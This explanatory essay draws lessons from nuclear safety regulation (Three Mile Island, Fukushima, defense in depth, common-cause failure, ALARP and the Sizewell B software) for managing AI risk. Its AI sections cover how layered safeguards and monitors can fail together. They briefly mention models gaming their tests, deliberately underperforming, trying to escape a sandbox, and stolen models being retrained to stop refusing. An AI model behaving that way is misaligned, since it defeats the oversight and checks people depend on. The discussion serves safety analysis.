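On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. This was a routine upset. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut down. The valve then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut while cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

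The emergency pumps started automatically, as assumed in the design-basis analysis. But the operators saw a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure. They concluded that the system was too full and cut the emergency flow, and about half the core melted.

The opening was tiny compared with the largest pipe. Safety analysts considered smaller breaks, but they concentrated on equipment failures and paid little attention to operators who might turn off working equipment. In the 1960s, General Electric had warned that the AEC's list left out small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. The Reactor Safety Study had found in 1975 that small leaks contributed more to the risk of core damage than large ones. In 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same type of valve stuck open and the operators also cut the emergency flow. That reactor was at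 low power and was not damaged, and the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in time.

One of the official inquiries, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, recommended that the NRC supplement its design-basis approach with quantitative risk assessment. The accident had shown that a plant able to survive the largest break may not survive every smaller one. A large break empties the system within seconds and leaves the operators little to decide, but a small leak can last for hours, during which they may misread their instruments.

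The list still helped, because engineers had sized the containment building for a large pipe break, and that left enough margin for a different accident. The building kept nearly all the dangerous radioactive material inside. Close to half the cladding reacted with steam, although the rule allows only 1% in a design-basis accident. When the resulting hydrogen burned, the pressure in the building rose to only about half its design limit.

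### Fukushima: the wrong size of wave

The list of accidents for Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's east coast, included a tsunami, but the assumed wave was too small. The plant's original design assumed a wave of 3.1 meters, based on the tsunami that reached Japan from Chile in 1960. In 2002, the owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 meters. On March 11, 2011, the water reached 14 to 15 meters above sea level, while the main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 meters above sea level. The earthquake that caused the tsunami had already cut off outside power. The flood then disabled the backup generators and electrical equipment, and the cores of three reactors melted.

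TEPCO had reason to expect a larger wave. In 2002, a government panel of seismologists concluded that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that the tsunami from such an earthquake could reach 15.7 meters at the plant. Managers doubted the calculation's assumptions and asked a professional society to study the method. They gave the 15.7-meter estimate to the regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

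A pass-or-fail rule gives nobody an incentive to look beyond the limit. Showing that the plant could survive 5.7 meters of water did not show what would happen at 10 or 15 meters. In a pipe break, slightly exceeding the temperature limit does a little extra damage, but a flood can disable all the equipment in a basement once it gets over the threshold. Nuclear engineers call this sudden jump in damage a cliff edge. Even a rough estimate of how the chance of flooding varied with wave height would have directed attention to the cliff edge.

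After the accident, an NRC task force recommended explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis, as Nourbakhsh describes. The NRC already had a few such rules, including one for plants that lose all alternating-current power. In 2012, it ordered every plant to assume the loss of both that power and normal access to cooling water, whatever the cause. Owners had to keep portable pumps and generators in protected places and show that they could use them to cool the fuel. The NRC made these requirements permanent by regulation in 2019. In Japan, a new regulator in 2013 required owners to take measures against severe accidents and reassess their tsunami hazards.

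The American order was deterministic, but unlike the older list, it started from the function the plant had lost, so nobody had to predict whether a flood, a storm or a fire would cause the loss. A rule like this can cover accidents that nobody has imagined, provided they end in the same loss.

### Capability thresholds as AI's list

AI's closest equivalent to a design-basis list is a set of capability thresholds with safeguards chosen in advance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has compared five companies' frameworks as they stood in 2025.

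Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set thresholds for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automating AI research. A model that crossed the first weapons threshold needed safeguards robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse, along with security that could stop most attackers from stealing it. The policy gave no measurable standard for either requirement and had not yet defined the safeguards for the next level. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had two levels in each area, High and Critical. A High model needed tighter security and safeguards against misuse and misalignment, and development of a Critical model had to stop.

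In these frameworks, the dangerous abilities correspond to the listed accidents and the safeguards to the emergency pumps. Neither framework sets a fixed standard for whether the safeguards work well enough, as the 2,200°F limit does for the pumps. An outsider could check that Anthropic had installed filters but could not tell from the policy how many dangerous requests the filters are allowed to miss.

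xAI did set numerical pass marks in its framework of August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test. They also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

The first of these marks is easy to verify. Under the 3/n rule, 60 refusals in a row on representative questions would confirm it at 95% confidence, and an independent tester could run that test in an afternoon. But the mark offers little protection against a persistent attacker. If a model answered one restricted question in 20 at random, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting at least one answer in 14 attempts. The honesty mark is even looser, since a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and pass.

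The Future of Life Institute also found that xAI had not tied these marks to any particular threat or safeguards. This is their most important difference from the cladding limit. Both stand in for something harder to measure, but experiments connect 2,200°F to the point at which cladding becomes dangerously brittle. Nobody has shown that harm becomes likely when a model's answer rate reaches 5% or its dishonesty rate reaches 50%, so these limits may offer little protection even though they are precise and verifiable.

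Reactor rules and capability thresholds also differ in what triggers protections. A reactor must have emergency pumps before it starts up, because the analysis assumes that the pipe will break. Most capability thresholds require stronger safeguards only after tests suggest that the model has the dangerous ability, so if the tests miss it, the model is left underprotected. A closer parallel to the reactor rule would be to assume the ability and require the safeguards from the start. Anthropic came close to this in May 2025, when it applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

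### Can a fixed list work for AI?

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five fields combine deterministic rules with estimates of probability. The paper argues that AI should do the same, but that current models make the deterministic half unworkable. Engineers can predict from physics how the parts of a reactor will behave, whereas developers train an AI model on data, and nobody has a blueprint of how the finished system works.

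Touzet and colleagues argue first that nobody can write a complete and stable list of AI accidents, because people use the same model in countless settings and new models gain abilities their developers did not foresee. One possible reply is to choose bounding scenarios, as the AEC did and the NRC did again after Fukushima. For example, a developer could assume that criminals have a complete copy of its model with all safeguards removed, without having to predict how they might obtain it. It could then ask whether something outside the model, such as screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, would still prevent a biological attack.

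Such scenarios would be useful, but they are harder to construct for AI than for a reactor. A reactor has a largest pipe and a known quantity of fuel, so physics limits how bad a pipe break can be. No comparable limit is known for what a future model might do with internet access. If analysts assume unlimited ability, every safeguard fails, and careful developers fail the test along with careless ones. If they assume less, they have to judge which abilities are credible, and nuclear regulators got that kind of judgment wrong even for machines they understood much better.

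The second objection is that models can find ways around rules. In specification gaming, a system meets the literal terms of its task while defeating the purpose, as when a program rewarded for passing tests alters the tests. Physical accidents, such as steam leaks, don't search for gaps in safety plans. Developers can partly address this by assuming in the scenario that a model is trying to escape from its sandbox (an isolated computing environment). They could then have skilled people and other models attack the sandbox, and require it to hold. Passing would depend on the strength of the sandbox rather than the model's good behavior. However, a more capable model might still find a hole that every tester missed.

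Touzet and colleagues also point out that nobody can directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as a loss of human control over AI. This alone does not rule out a design-basis approach, because regulators license nuclear plants without testing a full meltdown. They rely on calculations backed by physics and by experiments on smaller equipment. AI researchers can run small experiments too, but they have no established theory for predicting a powerful system's behavior from a weaker one's. They also don't know which measurements would give warning of a loss of control.

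Regular revision could address some of these problems. Touzet and colleagues want developers to update their risk models continually with new test results and incidents. Nuclear regulators similarly added failed shutdowns and total power losses to their rules after experience exposed them. AI regulators could adapt the 50°F rule by deciding in advance how large a change in a model's test scores or access to tools would require a new analysis. But nuclear regulators often took years to add an accident, while AI developers replace their models within months. Revision after an accident would also come too late if the accident were irreversible.

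Touzet and colleagues' preferred remedy is research into AI systems with provable components. For example, a small program could sit between a model and a bank's payment system and block any transfer above $1,000. Engineers might prove mathematically that no command from the model can make this program approve a larger payment. The proof would hold even if the model were far more capable than expected or actively hostile, which answers the second objection for that one danger. The program wouldn't stop the model from making 10,000 payments of $999 unless the engineers had thought to limit the total. Proving that a model never helps anyone build a weapon is much harder, because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of such help.

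Touzet and colleagues go further, arguing that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero and that regulators should demand deterministic proofs against them. Reactor rules have never achieved this. Meeting them shows that a plant survives particular accidents under particular assumptions, and the remaining risk comes from everything outside those assumptions. A proof about software has the same limitation because it depends on the specification and the hardware.

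Touzet and colleagues expect hard guarantees to become necessary at about the level of ability where models outgrow ordinary tests or deliberately underperform on them. A developer who relies on a capability test to trigger the stronger rules might therefore apply them too late. Regulators would have to require the provable parts earlier, while the tests still work.

The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, comes closest to the strict approach that Touzet and colleagues want. It certifies a submarine only on verifiable evidence, such as measurements of hull strength and records of where the metal came from. It excludes probabilistic risk assessments because nobody can verify them. But Touzet and colleagues note that engineers studying the fire risk of new lithium-ion batteries in submarines had no such evidence and went back to estimating likelihoods. A newly trained AI model has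 even less of a record than those batteries did.

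## Defense in depth: several layers of protection

Defense in depth means using several successive layers of protection. Unlike a fixed list of accidents, it offers some protection against accidents that nobody listed, because one layer can work even if nobody foresaw why the layers before it would fail. At Three Mile Island, for example, the containment building held in the radioactive material from an accident its designers had not planned for.

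Defense in depth is older than commercial nuclear power in the United States. The NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History* traces it to the same 1957 study that put the possible deaths from a severe accident at 3,400. In that study, officials promised to require "multiple lines of defense" before licensing a reactor. Engineers first applied the idea to physical barriers, which in a water-cooled reactor are the fuel pellets, the cladding around them, the sealed cooling system and the containment building. But cladding melts if the pumps stop, so engineers later added layers to keep the barriers intact.

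*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out the standard version of defense in depth, which has five levels. Each level takes over when the one before it fails.

| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
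| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control systems and surveillance |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Built-in safety equipment and accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra measures and accident management |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large radioactive release | Emergency response outside the plant |

The emergency pumps that cool the core after a pipe break belong to level 3. The portable pumps that the NRC ordered after Fukushima belong to level 4.

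For an ammonia tank, defense in depth would mean a cooling system that keeps the pressure down, a relief valve in case the cooling fails, a wall around the tank to catch a spill, and a siren to warn the town. People often confuse this with redundancy and safety margin. A second, identical relief valve would be redundancy, and steel twice as thick as the pressure requires would be a safety margin. INSAG-10 treats redundancy and margins as ways to make an individual level of defense more reliable.

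INSAG-10 also bars operators from running a plant without one level of defense just because the others still work, and from using accident management to excuse a poor design. Inspectors can enforce both rules without estimating probabilities.

### Layers by rule or layers by calculation

Engineers disagree about when a plant needs another layer. Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers described two schools of thought in a paper attached to *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999). That document is a letter to the NRC's chairman from the agency's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

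One school, called structuralists, asks throughout a design, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" and requires something to cope with each failure. Structuralists believe a reactor must have a containment building and an emergency plan no matter how unlikely an accident appears to be. Rationalists start with numerical targets, use probabilistic risk assessment to show that the plant meets them, judge how uncertain the result is, and add layers of protection to make up for the uncertainty. The committee acknowledged that under the rationalist approach, a reactor could conceivably meet its target for radioactive releases without a containment building.

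The rationalist method needs a risk estimate and a trustworthy measure of how wrong it could be. If neither is available, regulators cannot use the method to find missing layers. A regulator who fully trusted General Electric's estimate for a failed reactor shutdown would have seen no need for a backup. A structuralist asks what happens if the shutdown fails, and the answer is the same whether the true odds of failure are one in 400 trillion or one in 1,000.

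Even the rationalist method uses fixed rules for risks that the models leave out. Risk assessments of the 1990s left out the damage that smoke from a fire could do to equipment, so the committee proposed prescribing measures against smoke. Today's models of AI catastrophe leave out much more, so a rationalist regulator of AI would have to prescribe layers of protection nearly everywhere.

The structuralist approach also has drawbacks. The committee wrote its letter partly because officials had used "seemingly arbitrary appeals" to defense in depth to resist changes that risk analysis supported, such as new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes. Analysts who look at one layer at a time can also miss an accident that bypasses several. Only risk assessment drew attention to one such accident, in which high-pressure cooling water bursts into weaker pipes that lead out of the containment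 building, so a single break both drains the reactor and bypasses the building.

Neither school has a reliable way to tell when a plant has enough layers. In a second letter in 2000, which the NRC history quotes, the committee called the required quality of each layer "to a large extent, a value judgment". A regulator who replaces a risk target with layers still has to decide how much safety to demand, but need not express that decision as a level of risk.

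Sorensen and colleagues recommended a compromise, with structuralist rules for a plant's main lines of defense and rationalist analysis for the details. They expected the rationalist approach to be the better foundation once risk models had improved. The newest American reactor rules, known as Part 53, also combine the two. They took effect on April 29, 2026, as an optional route to a license, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense in depth* (2026), owners must provide enough defense in depth to compensate for uncertainties in their safety analysis, which fits the rationalist approach. But for events other than design-basis accidents, they may not rely on a single design feature, human action or program, "no matter how robust". Part 53's definition of the term in the Code of Federal Regulations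 requires at least two "independent and redundant" layers. An inspector can easily count the layers, but establishing that they are independent is much harder.

### What independence is worth

Suppose three layers each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times (100 × 100 × 100).

This makes layers attractive when a risk target is hard to verify. By the 3/n rule, confirming a failure rate of one in a million directly takes three million trials without a failure. Confirming a rate of one in 100 for each of the three layers takes only 300 such trials per layer, or 900 in total. IAEA advisers likewise wrote in INSAG-10 that when the levels are independent, each component needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can work out its failure rate from experience.

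Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures have a cause that disables all three. Let p be the chance that one layer fails and β the shared fraction of its failures. The chance that all three fail is then about

βp + [(1 − β)p]³.

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is less than 0.000001. The layers fail together about five times in 10,000, 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

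Adding layers that share a weakness barely reduces the risk. Two layers with the same 5% overlap would fail together 5.9 times in 10,000. A third lowers this to 5.0, and further layers with the same weakness would leave it there. Making all three layers ten times as reliable cuts the total risk only tenfold, compared with a thousandfold if they were independent. The most useful thing an engineer can do is find and remove the shared cause.

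Engineers call this common-cause failure, the failure of several protections for one shared reason. The flood at Fukushima caused one. INSAG-10 singles out fires, floods and earthquakes because they can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to deal with it. Designers guard against common-cause failure by separating equipment, for instance with a fire wall between two sets of cables, and by using different kinds of equipment for the same job, such as one pump that runs on steam and another that runs on electricity. An inspector can check that these measures are in place. The checks rule out particular shared causes, but an inspector can't check for one that nobody has thought of.

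Nuclear engineers still struggle to keep levels of protection independent. In the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), the agency's advisers concluded that plants needed more independence between levels. They were also concerned about small modular reactors, because several may stand on one site and share a control room or a cooling pool. If a safety analysis assumes that only one reactor can fail at a time, a single earthquake could damage several and cause a far larger radioactive release than the analysis allowed for.

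Testing cannot easily establish independence either. In the three-layer example, at most one in 10,000 of a layer's failures can be shared if the shared cause is to add no more than one in a million to the system's failure probability. Confirming that would take 30,000 failures of the layer, none of them shared. At one failure per 100 trials, that means three million trials, as many as it would take to verify the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with separately written flight software. Testing the layers separately therefore reduces the number of trials from three million to 900 only if there is some other good reason to believe that the layers are independent.

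### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions of a program fail independently when different programmers write them without communicating. Separate authorship seemed to be a reason to expect independence, because the programmers would probably make different mistakes.

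Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program from the same specification. The program, part of an imaginary antimissile system, had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results was wrong.

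Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, gives about 127 as the number of cases on which two or more programs should have failed together at these failure rates if they were independent. Two or more programs actually failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

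The distance between the universities made no apparent difference. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of the points is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student remembered only one of these possibilities. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming also made several mistakes that appeared in other students' programs.

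Supporters of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it. The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that a system built from multiple versions might be less reliable than predicted by a calculation that assumes independent failures. They did not say that multiple versions were useless.

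In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the 1986 specification to coding agents running models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, and had them write programs in three languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. In a million random test cases, there were 429 on which two or more of the 48 failed together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Some of these shared failures were between programs in different languages, and some were between programs by different agents.

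Even so, several versions were better than one. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed. But groups of independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have averaged fewer than one failure. Assuming independence would therefore have underestimated the average group's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

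The two teams explain the shared mistakes differently. Knight and Leveson believed that their specification was sound and that the students had misunderstood geometry or computer arithmetic. Ron and colleagues trace many of their agents' failures to difficult or ambiguous passages in the same specification. On either account, some parts of the problem are hard for almost everyone, so hiring more programmers does little to protect against mistakes there.

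### AI components in nuclear plants

Regulators now have to decide how to regulate AI in nuclear plants. INSAG-10 gave them a starting point for ordinary software. It lists software reliability and common-cause effects among the problems that probabilistic methods handle badly, and says designers should limit the influence of both through deterministic design.

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). A briefing by the regulators, hosted by the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024), lists the use of existing safety and security engineering principles first among the paper's main topics, which also include human factors and the management of AI over its lifetime. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the paper also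 covers how to manage an AI system based on its degree of autonomy and the consequences of its failure.

Applying those two criteria doesn't require a failure rate. An AI system that suggests when to replace a bearing can do little damage if a human engineer reviews the suggestion. A system that controls a cooling valve by itself could do a great deal of damage even if it rarely fails. Under the older principles, the designer of the second system would have to assume that the AI will fail and provide a simpler backup, such as a hard-wired circuit that shuts down the reactor when the temperature gets too high. The plant's safety would then depend mainly on the circuit, which engineers know how to test.

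The three agencies said their paper was neither a set of requirements nor guidance, and that any future rules would go through each agency's usual procedures. The NRC describes the paper as a set of guiding principles on *Externally Focused*, its web page about work with outside partners.

### What an AI developer's layers share

Developers of advanced AI use layers too. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter what users send and what the model answers. They monitor its use for signs of trouble, limit who can use it and which tools it can reach, and prepare to respond to incidents by banning users or withdrawing the model. Training corresponds roughly to level 1 in the nuclear scheme, and incident response to levels 4 and 5. The UK's AI Security Institute says monitoring is becoming less dependable as models grow more capable.

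An outsider can confirm that each of these layers exists, but the layers could share several causes of failure. A nuclear plant can surround an AI component with steel, concrete and simple circuits, whereas most of an AI developer's layers are software that one company designed, and some are AI models themselves.

The most obvious is the company's written policy on what counts as a dangerous request. Developers may use the same policy to train the model, build the filters and instruct the monitors. If the policy's writers did not realize that a certain laboratory technique could help make a weapon, all three layers would let questions about it through while working as intended. The policy plays the same role as the specification in the programming experiments.

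The layers may also share a trigger. Most capability thresholds require added safeguards only after tests detect a dangerous ability, so one misleading result can leave stronger filters, closer monitoring and tighter access all missing.

A filter built from the same model it guards may share its blind spots. Buying the filter from another company should help, but it may still miss some of the same requests, since in the coding results agents running different companies' models still failed on the same inputs. The size of the overlap may be quite different for filters, because recognizing a dangerous request is a different task from writing code.

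Attackers can make layers fail together even if the layers have nothing in common. Suppose each of three layers stops 99% of attackers on average. One attacker in 100 is an expert who beats any given layer half the time, and the rest beat each layer about once in 200 attempts. An expert gets through all three layers one time in eight, so about one attacker in 800 gets through. Multiplying the three layers' average failure rates would give one in a million. Testers would miss this if they measured each layer's average success rate separately. They would need to hire expert attackers and let them work on the complete system.

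Touzet and colleagues observe that published estimates of AI risk tend to leave out such dependencies. In the three-layer example, leaving them out makes a system look 500 times safer than it is.

A regulator could address part of the problem with deterministic requirements. One, adapted from the single-failure rule for reactors, would require that if any one layer is switched off, the others still stop a listed set of attacks. Another would make developers disclose which layers use the same underlying model, training data, policy or staff, and require at least one important layer that shares none of these with the others. The nuclear rule against running with a level missing also applies directly, so a developer whose monitoring system broke down would have to restrict the model until monitoring was restored. An inspector could check compliance with all of these requirements, although the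 checks would not reveal a common cause of failure that everyone had overlooked.

Theft would be the hardest test for current systems. A thief who copies a model's trained parameters and runs it elsewhere escapes the developer's filters, monitoring and access limits, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model. The thief can then train the model to stop refusing requests. Even if a developer accurately lists five layers of protection against a biological attack, one theft could remove them all. Only protections outside the developer's control, such as DNA screening, would remain.

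## ALARP: reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

Defense in depth gives designers no clear point to stop adding layers. British safety law bases that decision on cost. In its simplest form, the ALARP duty ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires no limit on total risk, only a comparison between how much the next safety measure would reduce risk and how much it would cost.

### A roof fall in a coal mine

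The test comes from a lawsuit over a mining accident. A section of underground roadway collapsed and killed a man named Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's mines. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive, according to the Government of Barbados' *Reasonably Practicable*, a set of slides on safety law. But the Coal Mines Act of 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that securing the road was not "reasonably practicable".

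In 1949, the Court of Appeal found for the widow in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Lord Justice Asquith described a computation in which the owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The law excuses the owner only if the two are grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

An owner must therefore pay for a safety measure even when it costs somewhat more than the reduction in risk is worth. The owner also carries the burden of proof, so not knowing how likely a roof fall is does not excuse doing nothing. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 later placed a similar duty on employers generally.

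### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable

The cost test alone would let a very dangerous plant operate if making it safer were expensive enough. British regulators added limits to prevent this. In 1987, the report of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station then planned for the east coast of England, recommended that the government's safety regulator publish guidelines on how much risk is tolerable. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), commissioned by the prime minister, describes the resulting scheme.

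The scheme divides risk into three regions. In the top region, the risk is unacceptable even if the operator has done everything reasonably practicable. In the middle region, it is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as ALARP requires. In the lowest region, it is "broadly acceptable" and inspectors stop pressing for improvements, although the operator's legal duty continues.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, defines the boundaries numerically. Radiation doses are measured in millisieverts (mSv). The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

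| What the figure covers | Upper level | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to a radiation worker | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Yearly dose to a member of the public | 1 mSv | 0.02 mSv |
| Yearly risk of death from accidents, member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

The two upper dose levels are legal limits. The 0.02 mSv objective comes from an annual risk of death that officials took as broadly acceptable, one in a million. The standard model of radiation harm assumes that each sievert (1,000 mSv) adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a fatal cancer, and that the added risk stays proportional to the dose even when the dose is small. Dividing one in a million by 5% per sievert gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv, which is about a quarter of the dose from a single transatlantic flight.

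Operators must meet the legal dose limits. If a plant exceeds any other upper level, ONR will consider shutting it down, but may let it continue operating if nothing reasonably practicable would help in the short term and the operator has a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can.

### How ALARP differs from its neighbors

ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", is a principle of radiation protection. The international body that recommends radiation standards wants doses kept that low, "taking into account economic and societal factors". ONR considers ALARA broadly equivalent to ALARP, and in practice both can lead to the same measures, such as lead shielding. But ALARP covers every kind of risk at work, not only radiation, and its gross disproportion test is specific to Britain. Under the international radiation principles, decisions need only be proportionate.

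Another common standard requires a new system to be no worse than the systems already in use. ALARP instead requires comparing a measure's cost with its benefit, so a system can meet either standard and fail the other. A new railway signal that is only as safe as the old one fails ALARP if a cheap modification would make it much safer. A plant slightly more dangerous than its predecessor could pass ALARP if removing the difference would cost billions. For AI, "no worse than existing models" would be a weak standard if existing models were already too dangerous.

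### One measure, three verdicts

Suppose the owner of an ammonia tank could spend £2 million on a second cooling system. Each year, the tank has a one in 10,000 chance of an accident that would kill 100 people, and the new system would halve that chance for 20 years. Officials value preventing a death at £2 million.

The expected number of deaths is now 0.01 per year (100 × 1/10,000). Halving it would prevent 0.005 deaths per year, or 0.1 over 20 years. This benefit is worth £200,000, a tenth of what the system costs.

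Whether a factor of ten is grossly disproportionate depends on how dangerous the tank already is. Fingleton reports that, in nuclear practice, an operator at the upper level can refuse a measure only if it costs ten times its benefit, while at the objective the factor falls to one. If the same 100 neighbors would die in any accident, each faces a yearly risk of one in 10,000, which is the upper level in the table, so the cooling system is exactly on the borderline.

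Now suppose the accident frequency is wrong by a factor of 100. If it is one in 100 per year, the benefit is £20 million and the ratio of cost to benefit is 0.1, so the owner should already have installed the system. If it is one in a million, the benefit is £2,000 and the ratio is 1,000. The neighbors' risk is then also at the objective, where the owner can refuse any measure that costs more than its benefit. The frequency therefore affects both the benefit of the measure and how far the cost must exceed that benefit before the owner can refuse.

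A hundredfold error is modest by the standards of early reactor estimates, and guesses about AI catastrophe vary much more. ALARP can still give firm answers when a measure is very cheap or very expensive. An alarm that costs £2,000 and halves the risk is worth buying even if the risk is one in a million. A £2 billion wall that also halves the risk would cost 100 times its benefit even if the risk were one in 100. Measures that are expensive but affordable are harder to judge, and for those the owner needs a risk estimate that other people trust.

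### Good practice in place of the number

British operators seldom do this arithmetic in full. They start from relevant good practice, the established measures that a safety regulator accepts as the normal way to satisfy ALARP. For a tank, these might include a certain grade of steel and an inspection every two years. Operators who follow these measures have a strong case, but they have to explain any departure. Fingleton found that most ALARP assessments in the nuclear sector rest on qualitative arguments. ONR's principles allow cost-benefit analysis as support but not as the whole argument.

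Good practice makes ALARP much easier to inspect, because an inspector can check equipment and records. Someone has also already judged, usually from long experience, that the measures are worth their cost. A new technology lacks both that experience and a settled list of measures.

Following good practice can also direct money to the wrong place. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives an example from Britain's defense laboratory. A software component and a mechanical part back each other up, and the mechanical part has a failure rate of one in 100. A third part, which can bring down the whole system by itself, has a failure rate of one in 100,000. If engineers treat the software as practically perfect because its makers followed a standard, the third part looks like the main weakness, so they plan to improve it. But if the software's failure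 rate is also one in 100 and the failures are independent, the pair fails together at a rate of one in 10,000, which is ten times the third part's rate.

### The software at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor that started up in 1995, strained this approach. Its primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, ran on about 100,000 lines of code. A much simpler secondary system used fixed wiring. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would guard against all faults and the secondary system only against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). Protection against the rarest faults would therefore depend on the software alone.

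The software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000), the assessors agreed that the evidence did not support this figure, but they would accept one in 1,000. Engineers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that the weaker figure was good enough.

The assessors had a great deal of evidence, but they could not easily turn any of it into a failure rate. Records of how the programmers worked show at best how well such methods do on average. The automated analysis of the code was the largest of its kind ever attempted, but it could not handle some of the most complex parts. The software was also tested intensively, but the test cases did not occur with the same frequencies as real emergencies would. Confirming a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands at 99% confidence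 takes about 46,000 representative demands without a failure. At five minutes per demand, that would take one simulator about 160 days. Engineers carried out a test on that scale after licensing.

The assessors therefore could not calculate how much risk another month of code review would remove, which is what the ALARP comparison needs. An official study group, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, explains that inspectors had to judge what was reasonably practicable from accepted good practice and engineering judgment. Because ordinary good practice was too thin for software this important, they used a "Special Case Procedure", under which they would typically look for:

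- compliance with international software standards and a quality assurance plan
- evidence that the written requirements were correct and that every design feature could be traced back to them
- checking by people independent of the programmers
- tests of the complete system in the plant, and controls on later changes
- a separate, independent examination of the finished product, including its code, tools and documents

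The inspectorate could also withhold consent without having to prove that the software was dangerous. In October 1991, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister said that the inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the plant's owner had made an acceptable safety case.

The exercise eventually succeeded, but Littlewood and colleagues called it very expensive for the "rather modest integrity" that the assessors accepted. They also said that British industries had yet to solve the problem of applying ALARP to software. The extra evidence may have raised the assessors' confidence more than it lowered the risk.

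Numbers remained important throughout. Engineers could use the plant's risk model to ask how much protection they needed from the software, even though nobody could measure exactly how much they had. The wired backup also helped. Littlewood shows that if a backup is simple enough to have a 99% chance of containing no design faults, and the complex main system fails once in 10,000 demands, engineers can claim that the pair fails only once in a million demands. This holds even if a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does. It assumes only that the main system is no more likely to fail when the backup is faulty, which is easier to believe than that two complex programs fail independently.

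### Disputes over what is reasonable

Fingleton's review argued that ALARP had become a ratchet, because inspectors and designers treat each new plant as a precedent that the next must match. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for a reactor design already proven abroad, some inspectors cited Sizewell B's 30-centimeter limit on lifts as good practice, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One alternative would have needed a 230-meter ramp. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. The same design also gained costly air filters that reduced emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

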